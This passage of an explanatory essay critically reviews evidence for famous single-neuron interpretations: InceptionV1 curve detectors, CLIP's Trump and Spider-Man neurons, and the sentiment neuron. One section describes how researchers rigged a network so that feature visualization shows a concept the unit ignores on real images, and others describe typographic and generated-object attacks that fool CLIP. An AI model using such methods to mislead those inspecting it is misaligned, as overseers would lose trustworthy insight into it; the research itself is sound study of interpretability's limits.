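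The 55% figure is less secure than the argument for it. Cammarata labelled the same number of images in every band, although the lowest bands contain the great majority of firings and the top bands are nearly empty. Changing a few labels at the low end would therefore move the total noticeably. The figure also counts flawed arcs as successes, and it comes from one labeller, who was also an author. The team didn't report the same calculation for a line detector or a random mixture of neurons in 3b, either of which would have shown how impressive 55% is. The evidence that strong firing means a curve is very good, but the evidence that nothing else regularly sets the neuron off is much weaker, and "purity" requires both.

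### Curves drawn to order

Clear curves are rare in photographs, so the team also made their own test images. They rotated natural images and recorded how all the curve neurons in the layer responded, which gave each neuron a tuning curve, a graph of its activation against orientation. Each graph had one smooth bump, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

They then wrote a program to draw curves of any orientation and radius. Neuroscientists use the same approach on living animals, sometimes to look for curve-detecting cells. The best drawings raised the artificial neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs, and matched the neurons' feature visualizations in orientation and curvature. Filling in the shape or changing its colours had little effect on the activations, and the neurons responded to a wide range of radii. They also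 responded partly to straight edges within a narrow band of angles, which makes sense if an edge is treated as a curve of infinite radius.

Drawn curves provide the strongest evidence for the causality claim because they isolate the curve from the other parts of an object. In a photograph of a clock, the response might come from the numerals, hands or glass front rather than the rim.

A curve detector might fire for any bent shape that points the right way. To test this, the team drew angles, each made of two straight lines meeting at a corner. The neurons responded when either line ran along the edge of their preferred curve, and most strongly when both did, which is when an angle looks most like a curve. The response grew as the team gradually rounded off the corner. The neurons therefore respond to angles but prefer curves. A detector built from line detectors would respond to angles in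 this way, which supports the team's account of at least some of the weak firing.

Although the neurons generally tolerate variation among curves, the drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius could move their response by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility in edge detectors as early as the second layer, and warned that searching over all the pixels, rather than just a curve's orientation and radius, would probably turn up worse examples.

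The researchers never explained a second oddity, which they called combing. Curve neurons respond more strongly to a curve with short lines sticking out at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The effect may come from wheels and clock faces, where spokes and markings meet a curved rim, or it may help to detect fur, or it may be a side effect of a shortcut in how the network builds its curve detectors. It also appears in a network trained on scenes rather than objects. An experiment on a macaque monkey's visual cortex, using a technique like feature visualization, produced a circle with lines protruding from it.

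Tests with drawn curves can also mislead. In these tests, neuron 406 in the following layer, 4a, appeared to detect upward-facing curves, with a puzzling extra response at two other orientations. The photographs that excited it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, which explained the extra response. The preference for curves was real, but the neuron is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

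### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) worked out from the network's weights how it detects a curve, whereas the work described so far looked only at the neurons' inputs and outputs. Edge detectors in the early layers combine to form crude line detectors. These combine to form better line detectors and small-curve detectors, which in turn combine to form the curve neurons in 3b.

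The weights follow the same rule at each step. At every point along the target curve, a short line or arc running in the same direction as the curve gets a positive weight. A matching curve in a photograph has such pieces along its whole length, and their contributions add up. An angle has them only along its two arms, so it excites the neuron less.

The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, far too many to explain one at a time. But the curve neurons are roughly rotated copies of one another, as are many of the line and edge detectors that feed them. Explaining one copy therefore covers the rest, which cuts the amount to explain by a factor of about fifty.

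To show that they understood the mechanism, the researchers rebuilt it. One of them set the weights of new neurons by hand, following the rule and without looking at the original weights. On drawn curves, the new neurons responded approximately as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations.

This is a demanding test, and few other famous neurons have faced a comparable one. A wrong explanation can seem to fit a page of top examples, but weights derived from it would probably not produce a working curve detector. The success was partial, because the artificial neurons didn't handle changes of colour and texture as the originals do. The rebuilt circuit therefore accounts for the geometry of curve detection but leaves much of the generality claim unexplained. The doubts about purity concern the weak responses to photographs, and a match on drawn curves provides little evidence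 about those.

There is less evidence that the network's answers depend on the curve neurons. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, says that the researchers put their hand-coded neurons into the network and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance, but it gives no figure. To interpret such a figure, a reader would also need to know how far performance falls without the curve neurons, because if it barely falls, almost any replacement would recover it.

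### Feature visualization and the causality claim

The team had also used feature visualization to argue that curves are what causes curve neurons to fire. Every time they optimized an image to excite one of these neurons, they got a curve, even when they pushed the procedure to produce varied images.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, challenged that kind of inference. They first modified InceptionV1 by adding a small classifier that distinguished photographs from the artificial images produced during feature visualization, with 99.49% accuracy. They used the classifier to switch what a new output unit copied. For example, the new unit could copy a unit that responds to feathers when shown photographs, and one that responds to doughnuts when shown artificial images. Feature visualization of the new unit would then show doughnuts, although the unit ignores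 them in photographs. When the researchers altered every unit in the output layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Nobody rigged the network that Cammarata's team studied. The demonstration matters because it proves that a unit's visualization and its everyday behaviour can come apart completely. To see whether anything similar happens in an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs of a class with how it processes the feature visualization of that class. If the visualization for "cat" is a fair guide to how the network handles cats, the two should activate similar neurons along the way. For each layer, they measured

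$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

where $s$ is the average rank correlation between the activations for two images. The pair is a photograph and a visualization of the same class for $s_{\text{vis}}$, two photographs of the same class for $s_{\text{same}}$, and photographs of different classes for $s_{\text{diff}}$. A score of 1 means that the network processes the visualization like another photograph of its class, and 0 means that the two have no more in common than a cat and an aeroplane.

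The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Unfamiliar photographs from two other collections, one made up entirely of objects outside ImageNet's categories, resembled one another far more than the visualizations resembled photographs, so unfamiliarity alone didn't explain the low score. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization is suitable for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

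Layer 3b lies in the part of the network where the score was low, but the experiment is only indirect evidence about the curve neurons, because it used visualizations of output units, for ten randomly chosen classes. An output unit is at the far end of the network, and the optimization can find many odd ways to excite it. A curve neuron is only a few layers from the pixels, so there are far fewer ways to excite it. One wouldn't expect a visualization of "cat" to activate the curve neurons as a photograph of a cat does, and its failure to do so doesn't mean that the visualization of a curve neuron is misleading.

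A mathematical argument by Geirhos and colleagues in the same work applies more directly. Feature visualization finds only a function's peak, which gives very little information about its values elsewhere. They proved that for any neural network there is another with the same highest and lowest points that behaves quite differently in between, so the peak alone can't guarantee a correct prediction about a new image. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't establish how often trained networks behave this way. The problem with 3b:379 does occur in between, at its weak and moderate activations.

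The causality claim still holds because it didn't depend on feature visualization. The OpenAI team had raised the same worry about non-extreme activations, so they sampled images at every activation strength and drew their own images. Without those checks, the visualizations would have been much weaker evidence than the team thought. Their article suggested that feature visualizations and dataset examples, which take seconds to look at, are together strong evidence of what a neuron does. The cup detector in 4a is a reason not to put much weight on such a quick inspection.

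### Missing orientations and double curves

The "family" claim seems the easiest of the four to check, and it wasn't quite true as stated. The tuning curves of the ten neurons in 3b leave two large gaps and some smaller ones when plotted around a circle. The team attributed this partly to "double curve" neurons, which are an exception in a layer known for tidy detectors. Each one responds to curves at two very different orientations and helps to fill the gaps.

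Superposition is one possible explanation. If the network represents more curve orientations than it has neurons available for them, some neurons must represent two. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) tested this idea by training sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. In layer 3b, the autoencoder covered only the branch where the curve neurons are concentrated. Gorton then measured how the resulting features responded to the 2020 team's drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to orientations that no single neuron covered.

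Gorton also decomposed one double curve neuron, number 359. It split mainly into three features, two of which each responded to curves at one orientation. The third still responded to both, and Gorton suspected that it was an autoencoder error. Results from two more autoencoders, trained with a heavier penalty on active features, supported this. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve features rose.

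Superposition would explain this trend, but the trend also means that whether the layer seems to contain a double-curve feature depends on a setting the experimenter chooses, and there is no independent way to tell which setting is right. Gorton presented the work as "a very early report" based on examples, and it doesn't include a systematic count. Its samples are better than those used for many labels, because the images were drawn at random from ten levels of activation rather than only from the top.

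Curve detectors also occur outside InceptionV1. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that they exist in every vision model his team had looked at. Annotators who went through about 6,600 features in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, also found curve detectors. Networks with different designs seem to need something like them, but that doesn't mean curve neurons are typical of the other neurons in any one network.

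### Ten detectors or one continuous family

The extra features in the gaps may be a product of the method rather than evidence that the network has more curve detectors than anyone had noticed. Orientation is continuous, so a method that can describe it only with separate directions has to divide it into pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows the effect in a simple case, using sparse autoencoders trained on points around a circle, which two coordinates describe completely. Given more features, the autoencoders divided the circle into narrower slices, and their training loss kept falling until the gains ran out after dozens of features. An autoencoder could therefore find as many curve features as its dictionary has room for.

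In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argue that the curve detector neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of a single object, a closed loop in the layer's activation space. In their view, a curve's orientation determines its position on the loop.

To look for it, they changed the building block of the autoencoder from a single direction to a group of directions, or block. An activation $x$ becomes a sum over the few blocks that are active:

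$$\hat{x} = \sum_{g} z_g D_g$$

$D_g$ holds the directions in block $g$, and $z_g$ is a short list of coordinates. The norm of $z_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction indicates which version is present, such as a left-facing or upward-facing curve. Training limits how many blocks can be active but lets the coordinates within an active block vary freely.

A single block stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop. Fel and colleagues then broke the loop down into waves, using the standard mathematics of repeating signals:

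$$m(\theta) = \sum_{\omega} \left(u_\omega \cos \omega\theta + v_\omega \sin \omega\theta\right)$$

Here $m(\theta)$ is the block's contribution for a curve at orientation $\theta$, minus its average, and $u_\omega$ and $v_\omega$ are fixed lists of numbers. The waves that repeat once, twice and three times per full turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% in all.

The faster waves narrow the range of orientations a neuron responds to. A neuron that read only the slowest wave would respond along a cosine, which is positive for half of all orientations. Adding the three waves in equal parts gives $\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta + \cos 3\theta$, whose central bump reaches zero at 45 degrees on either side. This is close to the angle at which Cammarata started to count a curve as facing the wrong way for 3b:379. Fel and colleagues use the wave that repeats twice to explain why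 some families of curve neurons respond alike to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees. The 2020 study reported weak responses of this kind, called echoes, in the layers before 3b.

Ten separate curve detectors and one continuous family are largely two descriptions of the same activity. If a set of neurons shares a smooth tuning curve, each rotated by a different amount, their joint activity traces a closed loop as the stimulus turns, and a few low-frequency waves describe most of that loop. Fel and colleagues prefer blocks partly because they describe activations in fewer bits than single directions do, but they measured that saving on a different network, DINOv3. Their block also had 16 dimensions, which was ample room for the whole family. However, the network applies its ReLU to each neuron separately, so dividing the loop among these ten neurons is not arbitrary, as dividing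 it along a different set of axes would be.

The continuous account explains gaps better. If the network represents orientation as a loop, it can represent an orientation that has no neuron of its own, because neurons tuned to nearby orientations respond in a particular proportion that the next layer can use. The "family" claim would then hold for the layer as a whole, despite the gaps between its ten best-known neurons, and the number of curve detectors in InceptionV1 would depend on how finely the circle is divided.

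## Person neurons in CLIP

In March 2021, an OpenAI team that again included Cammarata and Olah described neurons in CLIP, a network OpenAI had trained on images and captions from the internet. These neurons each seemed to respond to a particular person or character, whether in a photograph, a drawing or a written name. The best known are the Spider-Man and Donald Trump neurons. The team compared them to cells that neuroscientists had found in the human brain in 2005, a discovery that had already led to an argument about what it means for one cell to stand for one person.

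### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes reached the hippocampus and nearby areas, which are important for memory. In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. In a second session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person, landmark, animal or object that had made a cell respond.

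Researchers obtained 993 recordings from patients' brains, each from a single cell or from a small cluster whose signals they couldn't separate. In 132 of these recordings, the cell or cluster responded clearly to at least one picture, but on average to only 2.8% of the pictures shown. One cell in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not for photographs of her with Brad Pitt, and barely or not at all for anyone else. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry". It didn't respond to other people dressed as Catwoman.

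Cells in a third recording responded to two buildings, the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the cells seem to have responded to what the patient thought the building was.

The researchers scored each recording by the chance that a picture of its subject would produce a stronger response than a picture of something else. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the Aniston cell scored 1.00. To pass, a recording had to score higher for its own subject than for any of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures, and 51 did. Only eight of the 993 recordings responded selectively to both a subject and its written name, as the Halle Berry cell did, although the researchers didn't test names in every session.

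### How many things one cell responds to

Journalists soon connected these cells with the "grandmother neuron", the hypothetical cell that fires for only one person. According to Discover (2009), the name comes from a story that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students. In the story, a surgeon helps a man with an overbearing mother by removing the 18,000 neurons that respond to her, and then moves on to grandmothers. So even in the story, many cells stood for one person, and their distinguishing feature was that they responded to nobody else.

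Quian Quiroga and colleagues didn't think they had found grandmother cells. Some of their recordings showed responses to two different people. A typical session also covered only 14 subjects in depth, so even a perfect score left nearly everything the patient knew untested. And if each cell responded to only one thing, the researchers would have been very lucky to come across that thing in half an hour. The day after its first test, the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. In *Sparse but not 'grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues (2008) accepted that such selective cells could in principle be grandmother cells, but gave several arguments that this was unlikely.

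The usual estimate of how many things each cell responds to comes from Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, three of whom also worked on the 2008 paper. Let $a$ be the fraction of all the things a person can recognize that would make a given cell respond. Suppose the cell responds to $s$ of the $S$ pictures shown. If every value of $a$ was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

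$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s}\, a^{s} (1-a)^{S-s}$$

For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1% and averages about 2%. A true grandmother cell would give the same curve if its one picture happened to be among the 100, so data from a single cell can't distinguish the two cases. Waydo and colleagues therefore pooled the cells they had recorded simultaneously, including those that responded to nothing. Across 1,425 recordings, their best estimate of $a$ was 0.54%. If an adult can recognize 10,000 to 30,000 things, each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them, and about five million cells respond to each thing.

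These numbers are rough. The model assumes that all cells share the same value of $a$, and it predicts about 16 responsive recordings in a typical session, twice as many as the researchers found. Cells therefore probably differ a lot, with some responding to several things and many to none. The estimate may also be too high, because the patients saw mostly familiar subjects and because electrodes miss cells that stay silent. In Discover, Quian Quiroga estimated that each cell responds to a few dozen things.

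Some researchers still defend grandmother cells. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in Discover that a cell could respond weakly to related people and still identify one person whenever its response passed a high enough threshold. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, calculated that grandmother cells could store information efficiently, but only alongside other cells that represent the input jointly. Bowers's argument resembles the defence of feature labels as applying only to strong activations, which also provide most of the evidence for the Trump neuron.

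### The Spider-Man and Trump neurons

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts both networks so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions, while the embeddings of mismatched pairs point in different directions. To classify a photograph, a user compares its embedding with those of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest caption.

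In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image networks of several CLIP models, concentrating on the mid-sized RN50-x4. Its last convolutional layer has 2,560 neurons and comes just before the network combines its responses from all parts of the image. These neurons receive only images, so they can respond to a name only when it appears as text in the picture.

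The Spider-Man neuron was the first that the team found. It fires for people in Spider-Man costumes, comics and drawings of the character, and images of the word "spider". In contrast, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to photographs of faces hardly reacts to drawings of faces or to text. The Spider-Man neuron's responses closely resemble those of the Halle Berry cell, but it also fires for actual spiders and spider-themed icons, so it isn't specific to the character. The team didn't find a Jennifer Aniston neuron, although a neuron for *Friends* fires for her.

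Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model it examined. The team studied the Trump neuron in RN50-x4 the way it had studied the curve detectors. Cammarata again labelled about 650 images, drawn from every band of activation, without seeing how strongly they activated the neuron.

More than 90% of the images that activated CLIP's Donald Trump neuron above 30 standard deviations were related to him. The neuron responds to his face, but also to caricatures, effigies, "Make America Great Again" hats and references to his border wall. It fires more weakly for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

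Whatever the shape of a distribution, at most about one value in 900 can lie thirty or more standard deviations above the average. The team had to check millions of images to fill the most extreme bands. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence of precision among the neuron's strongest responses, but it doesn't measure recall or the precision of an ordinary firing. Goh and colleagues point out that any pictures of Trump that the neuron missed would be lost among the huge number of images with activations near zero.

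A second experiment partly fills this gap. The team searched Google Images for photographs of 11 people speaking at a microphone, including Trump, Pence, Hillary Clinton, Barack Obama and Steve Jobs, and measured the neuron's median activation for each. Trump's photographs produced the strongest response. The team thought the responses to the others roughly matched how closely people associate them with him. But it had kept only photographs that showed each person's face clearly, which are the easiest to recognize. The neuron's recall on ordinary pictures of Trump, in a crowd or seen from behind, remains unknown.

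The most negative activations came from musicians such as Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., and rainbow flags. Only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, so the team searched for each subject and took the top ten results without looking at their activations. These images reliably produced values about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. The pattern seems real, but the ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the next layer receives the same value from this neuron for a rainbow flag as for any other picture that doesn't activate it.

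The team labelled more than 400 images for another neuron in the same way and found that its top examples were not typical. Its strongest activations come from African flags, country names and other national symbols, and the word "Ghana" activates it most. At medium strength, which is far more common, it mostly responds to people's ethnicity.

CLIP can also treat a written word like the object it names, which can greatly change its output. One neuron fires both for waste containers and for the written word "trash", so the team printed "trash" eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A classifier built on CLIP then labelled 95.4% of the altered photographs as waste containers. The word could have affected many neurons at once, so this doesn't measure what the waste-container neuron contributes on its own.

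### A topic more than a person

Goh and colleagues reported that most of the people CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own. The network represents them through combinations of neurons, often ones for related subjects. The Trump neuron, for instance, helps to represent Pence. Whether a person gets a neuron seems to depend partly on chance, partly on how often they appear in the training data, and partly on how strongly others react to them. OpenAI collected that data in 2019, and the team guessed that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron.

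The team preferred to think of these neurons as a visual version of a "topic feature", which in a language model responds to words on a common subject. "Grandmother neuron" didn't fit because the neurons also fire for things associated with the person. Neuroscientists had used "concept neuron" for similar cells in the brain, but the team worried that the term would encourage people to read too much into the artificial ones.

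The topic label is the better description because it predicts that the neuron will fire for the hats, the wall and Mike Pence, all of which would be false alarms for a "Donald Trump detector". It also suggests that if someone used the neuron with a low threshold to find photographs of Trump, many of the wrong results would probably be other politicians and political slogans. The popular label still fits the neuron's strongest responses.

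### Four scores for ten neurons

Bocini (2025) studied the same layer of the same model in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis written in Gabriel Kreiman's laboratory at Harvard. Kreiman also co-wrote the 2005 study. Bocini chose ten neurons that looked highly selective, including the Trump neuron, and gave each four scores between 0 and 1.

**Selectivity** compares a neuron's activations on pictures of its concept with those on other pictures:

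$$S = \Phi\left(\frac{J d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two average activations divided by the typical spread of the activations, $J$ is a small correction for sample size, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width, $S$ is the chance that a picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a picture of something else does. The Aniston cell reached 1.00 on essentially the same score.

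**Causal impact** measures how far the image's embedding moves when the experimenter sets the neuron to zero or doubles its activation. If $E$ is the original embedding and $E_\lambda$ the embedding after multiplying the neuron's activation by $\lambda$, the shift is

$$\Delta_\lambda = \frac{\lVert E_\lambda - E \rVert}{\lVert E \rVert}$$

Bocini averages $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_2$ over pictures of the concept to get a mean shift $\bar\Delta$. The score is $C = 1 - e^{-\bar\Delta}$.

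**Robustness** compares the neuron's average activation on clean pictures with its average on altered ones. Some alterations add noise or shuffle parts of the image, and others are adversarial, meaning small changes designed to disrupt the network. A score of 1 means the average didn't change, and a change in either direction lowers the score.

**Human recognition** is the share of selected pictures in which people recognized the concept. Some of the pictures show the concept and activate the neuron strongly, and the others are artificial images optimized to activate it as much as possible. The 110 participants typed two words for what they saw in each picture.

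| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion model | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 |
| Trump | 1.000 | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 |
| Fire | 1.000 | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.000 | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 |
| Puppies | 1.000 | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 |
| Raised hand | 0.999 | 0.177 | 0.234 | 0.840 |
| Droplets | 1.000 | 0.157 | 0.313 | 0.634 |
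| Sailboat | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| Australia | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.314 | 0.328 |
| Mushrooms | 1.000 | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 |

All ten neurons score almost exactly 1 for selectivity, partly because Bocini picked them for it and partly because the formula compresses high values. A neuron passes 0.99 once $d$ reaches about 3.3, and the Trump neuron's $d$ is 8.36. The scores confirm that the Trump neuron separates pictures of Trump from the comparison pictures very well, but they are too close together to rank the ten neurons. The thesis is right that selectivity alone leaves a lot out.

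The other three scores are harder to interpret. The Trump neuron's causal score of 0.279 corresponds to an average shift of about 33% of the embedding's length. Bocini gives no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear whether this is unusually large for one neuron out of 2,560. The score also measures only the size of the shift, not its direction. CLIP matches images to captions by the angle between their embeddings, so lengthening the embedding by a third without changing its direction would produce the same score but change none of CLIP's answers. Even if the direction did change, the change might have nothing to do with Trump.

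A much better test of the Trump neuron's role than the length of a shift would be to remove the neuron and check whether this weakens the match between Trump's photographs and captions that name him, without affecting other captions. Goh and colleagues had already done something similar for emotions. They identified the image neurons that contribute most to captions such as "I feel jealous", then raised the top neuron's activation on a blank image and confirmed that CLIP's score for that emotion word went up.

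The robustness score of 0.239 means that the altered pictures changed the neuron's average activation by roughly a factor of four. Some of this change is expected, because adversarial changes are designed to disrupt the network, and a picture with up to three quarters of its pieces shuffled has lost much of what makes a face recognizable, even if people can still guess who it is. The original gap was so large that a Trump picture could lose three quarters of its activation and still activate the neuron more than most other pictures do, but the score doesn't measure whether this happens.

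Human recognition depends heavily on the pictures and the words people choose for them. The puppies neuron has the lowest score of the ten, even though people recognize puppies easily. For the Trump neuron, people recognized between 64% and 66% of the pictures altered by noise, shuffling or adversarial changes. They recognized none of the optimized images, which looked like abstract patterns but activated the neuron more strongly than any of the real photographs.

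Bocini takes this as evidence that what excites the neuron most differs from what it means to people. The point is fair, and it complements the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that a neuron's peak is a poor guide to its everyday behaviour. But the result depends on the optimization method. Bocini used one that optimizes for high activation with few constraints, and notes that another common method gives more recognizable images, often at lower activations. The "Trump" label therefore holds for the kinds of pictures people post online, but not for images designed to excite the neuron.

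The thesis's broader conclusions rest on very little data. Bocini reports that the average of the first three scores predicts human recognition better than selectivity does, but selectivity hardly varies among these neurons, so almost any other measure would predict better. The reported rank correlation between that average and human recognition is 0.33 (p = 0.347). With only ten neurons, it would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant.

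Some of the thesis's numbers are also inconsistent. The Arabic neuron has "zero causality" according to the main table's caption, but its causal score in the table is 0.207, the fourth-highest of the ten. The reported correlation with human recognition is 0.33, but recalculating it from the table gives about 0.09. The thesis also reports a strong trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a rank correlation of −0.76, but the scores in the table give about 0.02. The individual measurements may still be sound, but the claimed relationships between them need a larger study.

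### Following a neuron's effect to the output

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) examined which captions a neuron pushes an image towards, a question that Bocini's causal score leaves open. The CLIP models it studied, mainly ViT-B-32, are vision transformers, whereas RN50-x4 is a convolutional network. ViT-B-32 cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, alongside one extra list that becomes the final embedding. Twelve layers update these lists. In each layer, "attention heads" copy information between lists, and then neurons process each list separately.

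A neuron can influence the embedding by several routes. It can write straight into the extra list, but in CLIP this direct effect is almost the same for every image. The experimenter can also ablate the neuron and measure the total change, but other neurons often make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore isolated a third route, in which the neuron writes to the patches and later attention heads carry that information into the final embedding. They call this the second-order effect. For neuron $n$ and image $I$, leaving out some details of scaling, it is

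$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l',h,i} p_i(I)\, a_i^{l',h}(I)\; P\, W^{l',h} w_n$$

The sum runs over every later layer $l'$, every attention head $h$ in it and every list $i$. The neuron's activation on list $i$ is $p_i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is how strongly that head attends to the list. The remaining terms don't depend on the image. The neuron's output direction is $w_n$, $W^{l',h}$ describes how the head transforms it, and $P$ converts the result into CLIP's embedding space.

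The researchers tested this on layer 9 by replacing every neuron's second-order effect with its average, which lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations with averages instead lowered accuracy only to 52.3%, because later parts of the network compensated. Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. A single direction per neuron captured 48.2% of the variation in these effects, and replacing each effect with its component along that direction hardly lowered accuracy.

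Captions and images share an embedding space, so each of these directions can be written as a weighted sum of caption embeddings. The method searches a large pool of words or descriptions for a small set whose weighted sum comes closest to the direction. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, it selected "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet" from a pool of common words. From a pool of longer descriptions, it selected ones of a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The images the neuron affected most showed both cars and boats.

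Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that neurons correspond to several, often unrelated, concepts. A list of texts is weak evidence for this, because the method returns as many texts as the experimenter asks for and needed 128 per neuron to come close to the original accuracy. Some lists are also coherent. Neuron 4 produced "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", which could all belong to a winter topic of the kind Goh and colleagues had in mind. Yachts, limousines and pinstripes might share a theme of luxury, but the bullmastiff is harder to explain.

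Stronger evidence comes from an attempt to fool the model. The researchers took the 100 neurons most important for telling two classes apart and found words linked to the wrong class through those neurons. They then had an image generator add the corresponding objects to pictures of the right class. To make CLIP mistake dogs for deer, for example, they generated pictures of dogs with objects that the neurons linked to deer. On average, 22.7 out of 100 such pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when they chose neurons at random. In four other pairs of classes, the rate was between 5.3 and 8.0 out of 100. The overlaps between concepts therefore affect CLIP's answers, although most of the pictures didn't fool it. The test used many neurons at once, so it doesn't show how much any one neuron contributed.

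None of this contradicts Goh and colleagues, because the two studies looked at different models and measured different things. Goh's team recorded which images make a neuron fire, while Gandelsman's team measured which captions its output favours. Goh's team had also reported polysemantic neurons in CLIP, including about a fifth of a small random sample. Some responded to concepts that share little more than part of a word, such as one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. But the later work makes it unsafe to assume that a typical CLIP neuron is as coherent as the Trump neuron.

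It also offers a way to test the Trump neuron. In RN50-x4, only one attention layer separates that neuron from the final embedding. Working out the direction in which the neuron shifts the embedding, then finding the captions closest to that direction, would show whether its output favours Trump in particular, politics in general, or something nobody has thought to look for.

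## The sentiment neuron and the GPT-2 neurons described by GPT-4

The best-known single neuron in a language model comes from a network trained at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon reviews. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. The network read each review one byte at a time (a byte is usually one character in English) and learned to predict the next byte, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

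It was an LSTM, a network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The summary was 4,096 numbers, one per neuron, which the network updated after every byte. To see what the summary contained, the team ran labelled reviews through the trained network and trained a simple classifier on the final 4,096 numbers from each review. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and uses the total to label the review positive or negative. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, it was right 91.8% of the time. The previous record, set by 30 models working together, was 90.2%.

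Radford and colleagues looked at how much each neuron contributed, and one stood out. On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, the distribution of its final values had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on this neuron classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 neurons together. Radford and colleagues took the 0.58-point gap as a sign that almost all of the network's information about sentiment was in this one neuron.

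They also steered the network by fixing the neuron's value at +1 or −1 at every step while it wrote new reviews. At +1 it wrote lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money. Some of the negative reviews also contained favourable sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. The effect looks real, but the evidence is a short table of random samples. The paper doesn't report how often the tone matched the setting or try the same thing with another neuron, so the size of the effect is unknown.

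### Removing the sentiment neuron

Donnelly and Roegiest, of the software company Kira Systems, later checked whether the classifier needed this neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). They used OpenAI's trained network and four sets of reviews: SST, IMDB, short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and customer reviews from Amazon. They trained one classifier on all the neurons, one on all except the sentiment neuron, and one on the sentiment neuron alone.

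| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and the gain on SST is only about two sentences. The other 4,095 neurons together outperform the sentiment neuron on every dataset. Radford and colleagues reported the neuron's accuracy on IMDB, where it comes closest to the full set of neurons. On the other three datasets, it falls about three points short of the full set, more than five times the gap in the original paper.

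Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 neurons drawn at random. Most of them beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of the results. Only about one in 41 random sets of this size would include the sentiment neuron, so its presence can't explain the result. The researchers also found other single neurons that rivalled its accuracy on SST, which is a fairer comparison than 100 neurons against one.

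### How a neuron can predict well without being needed

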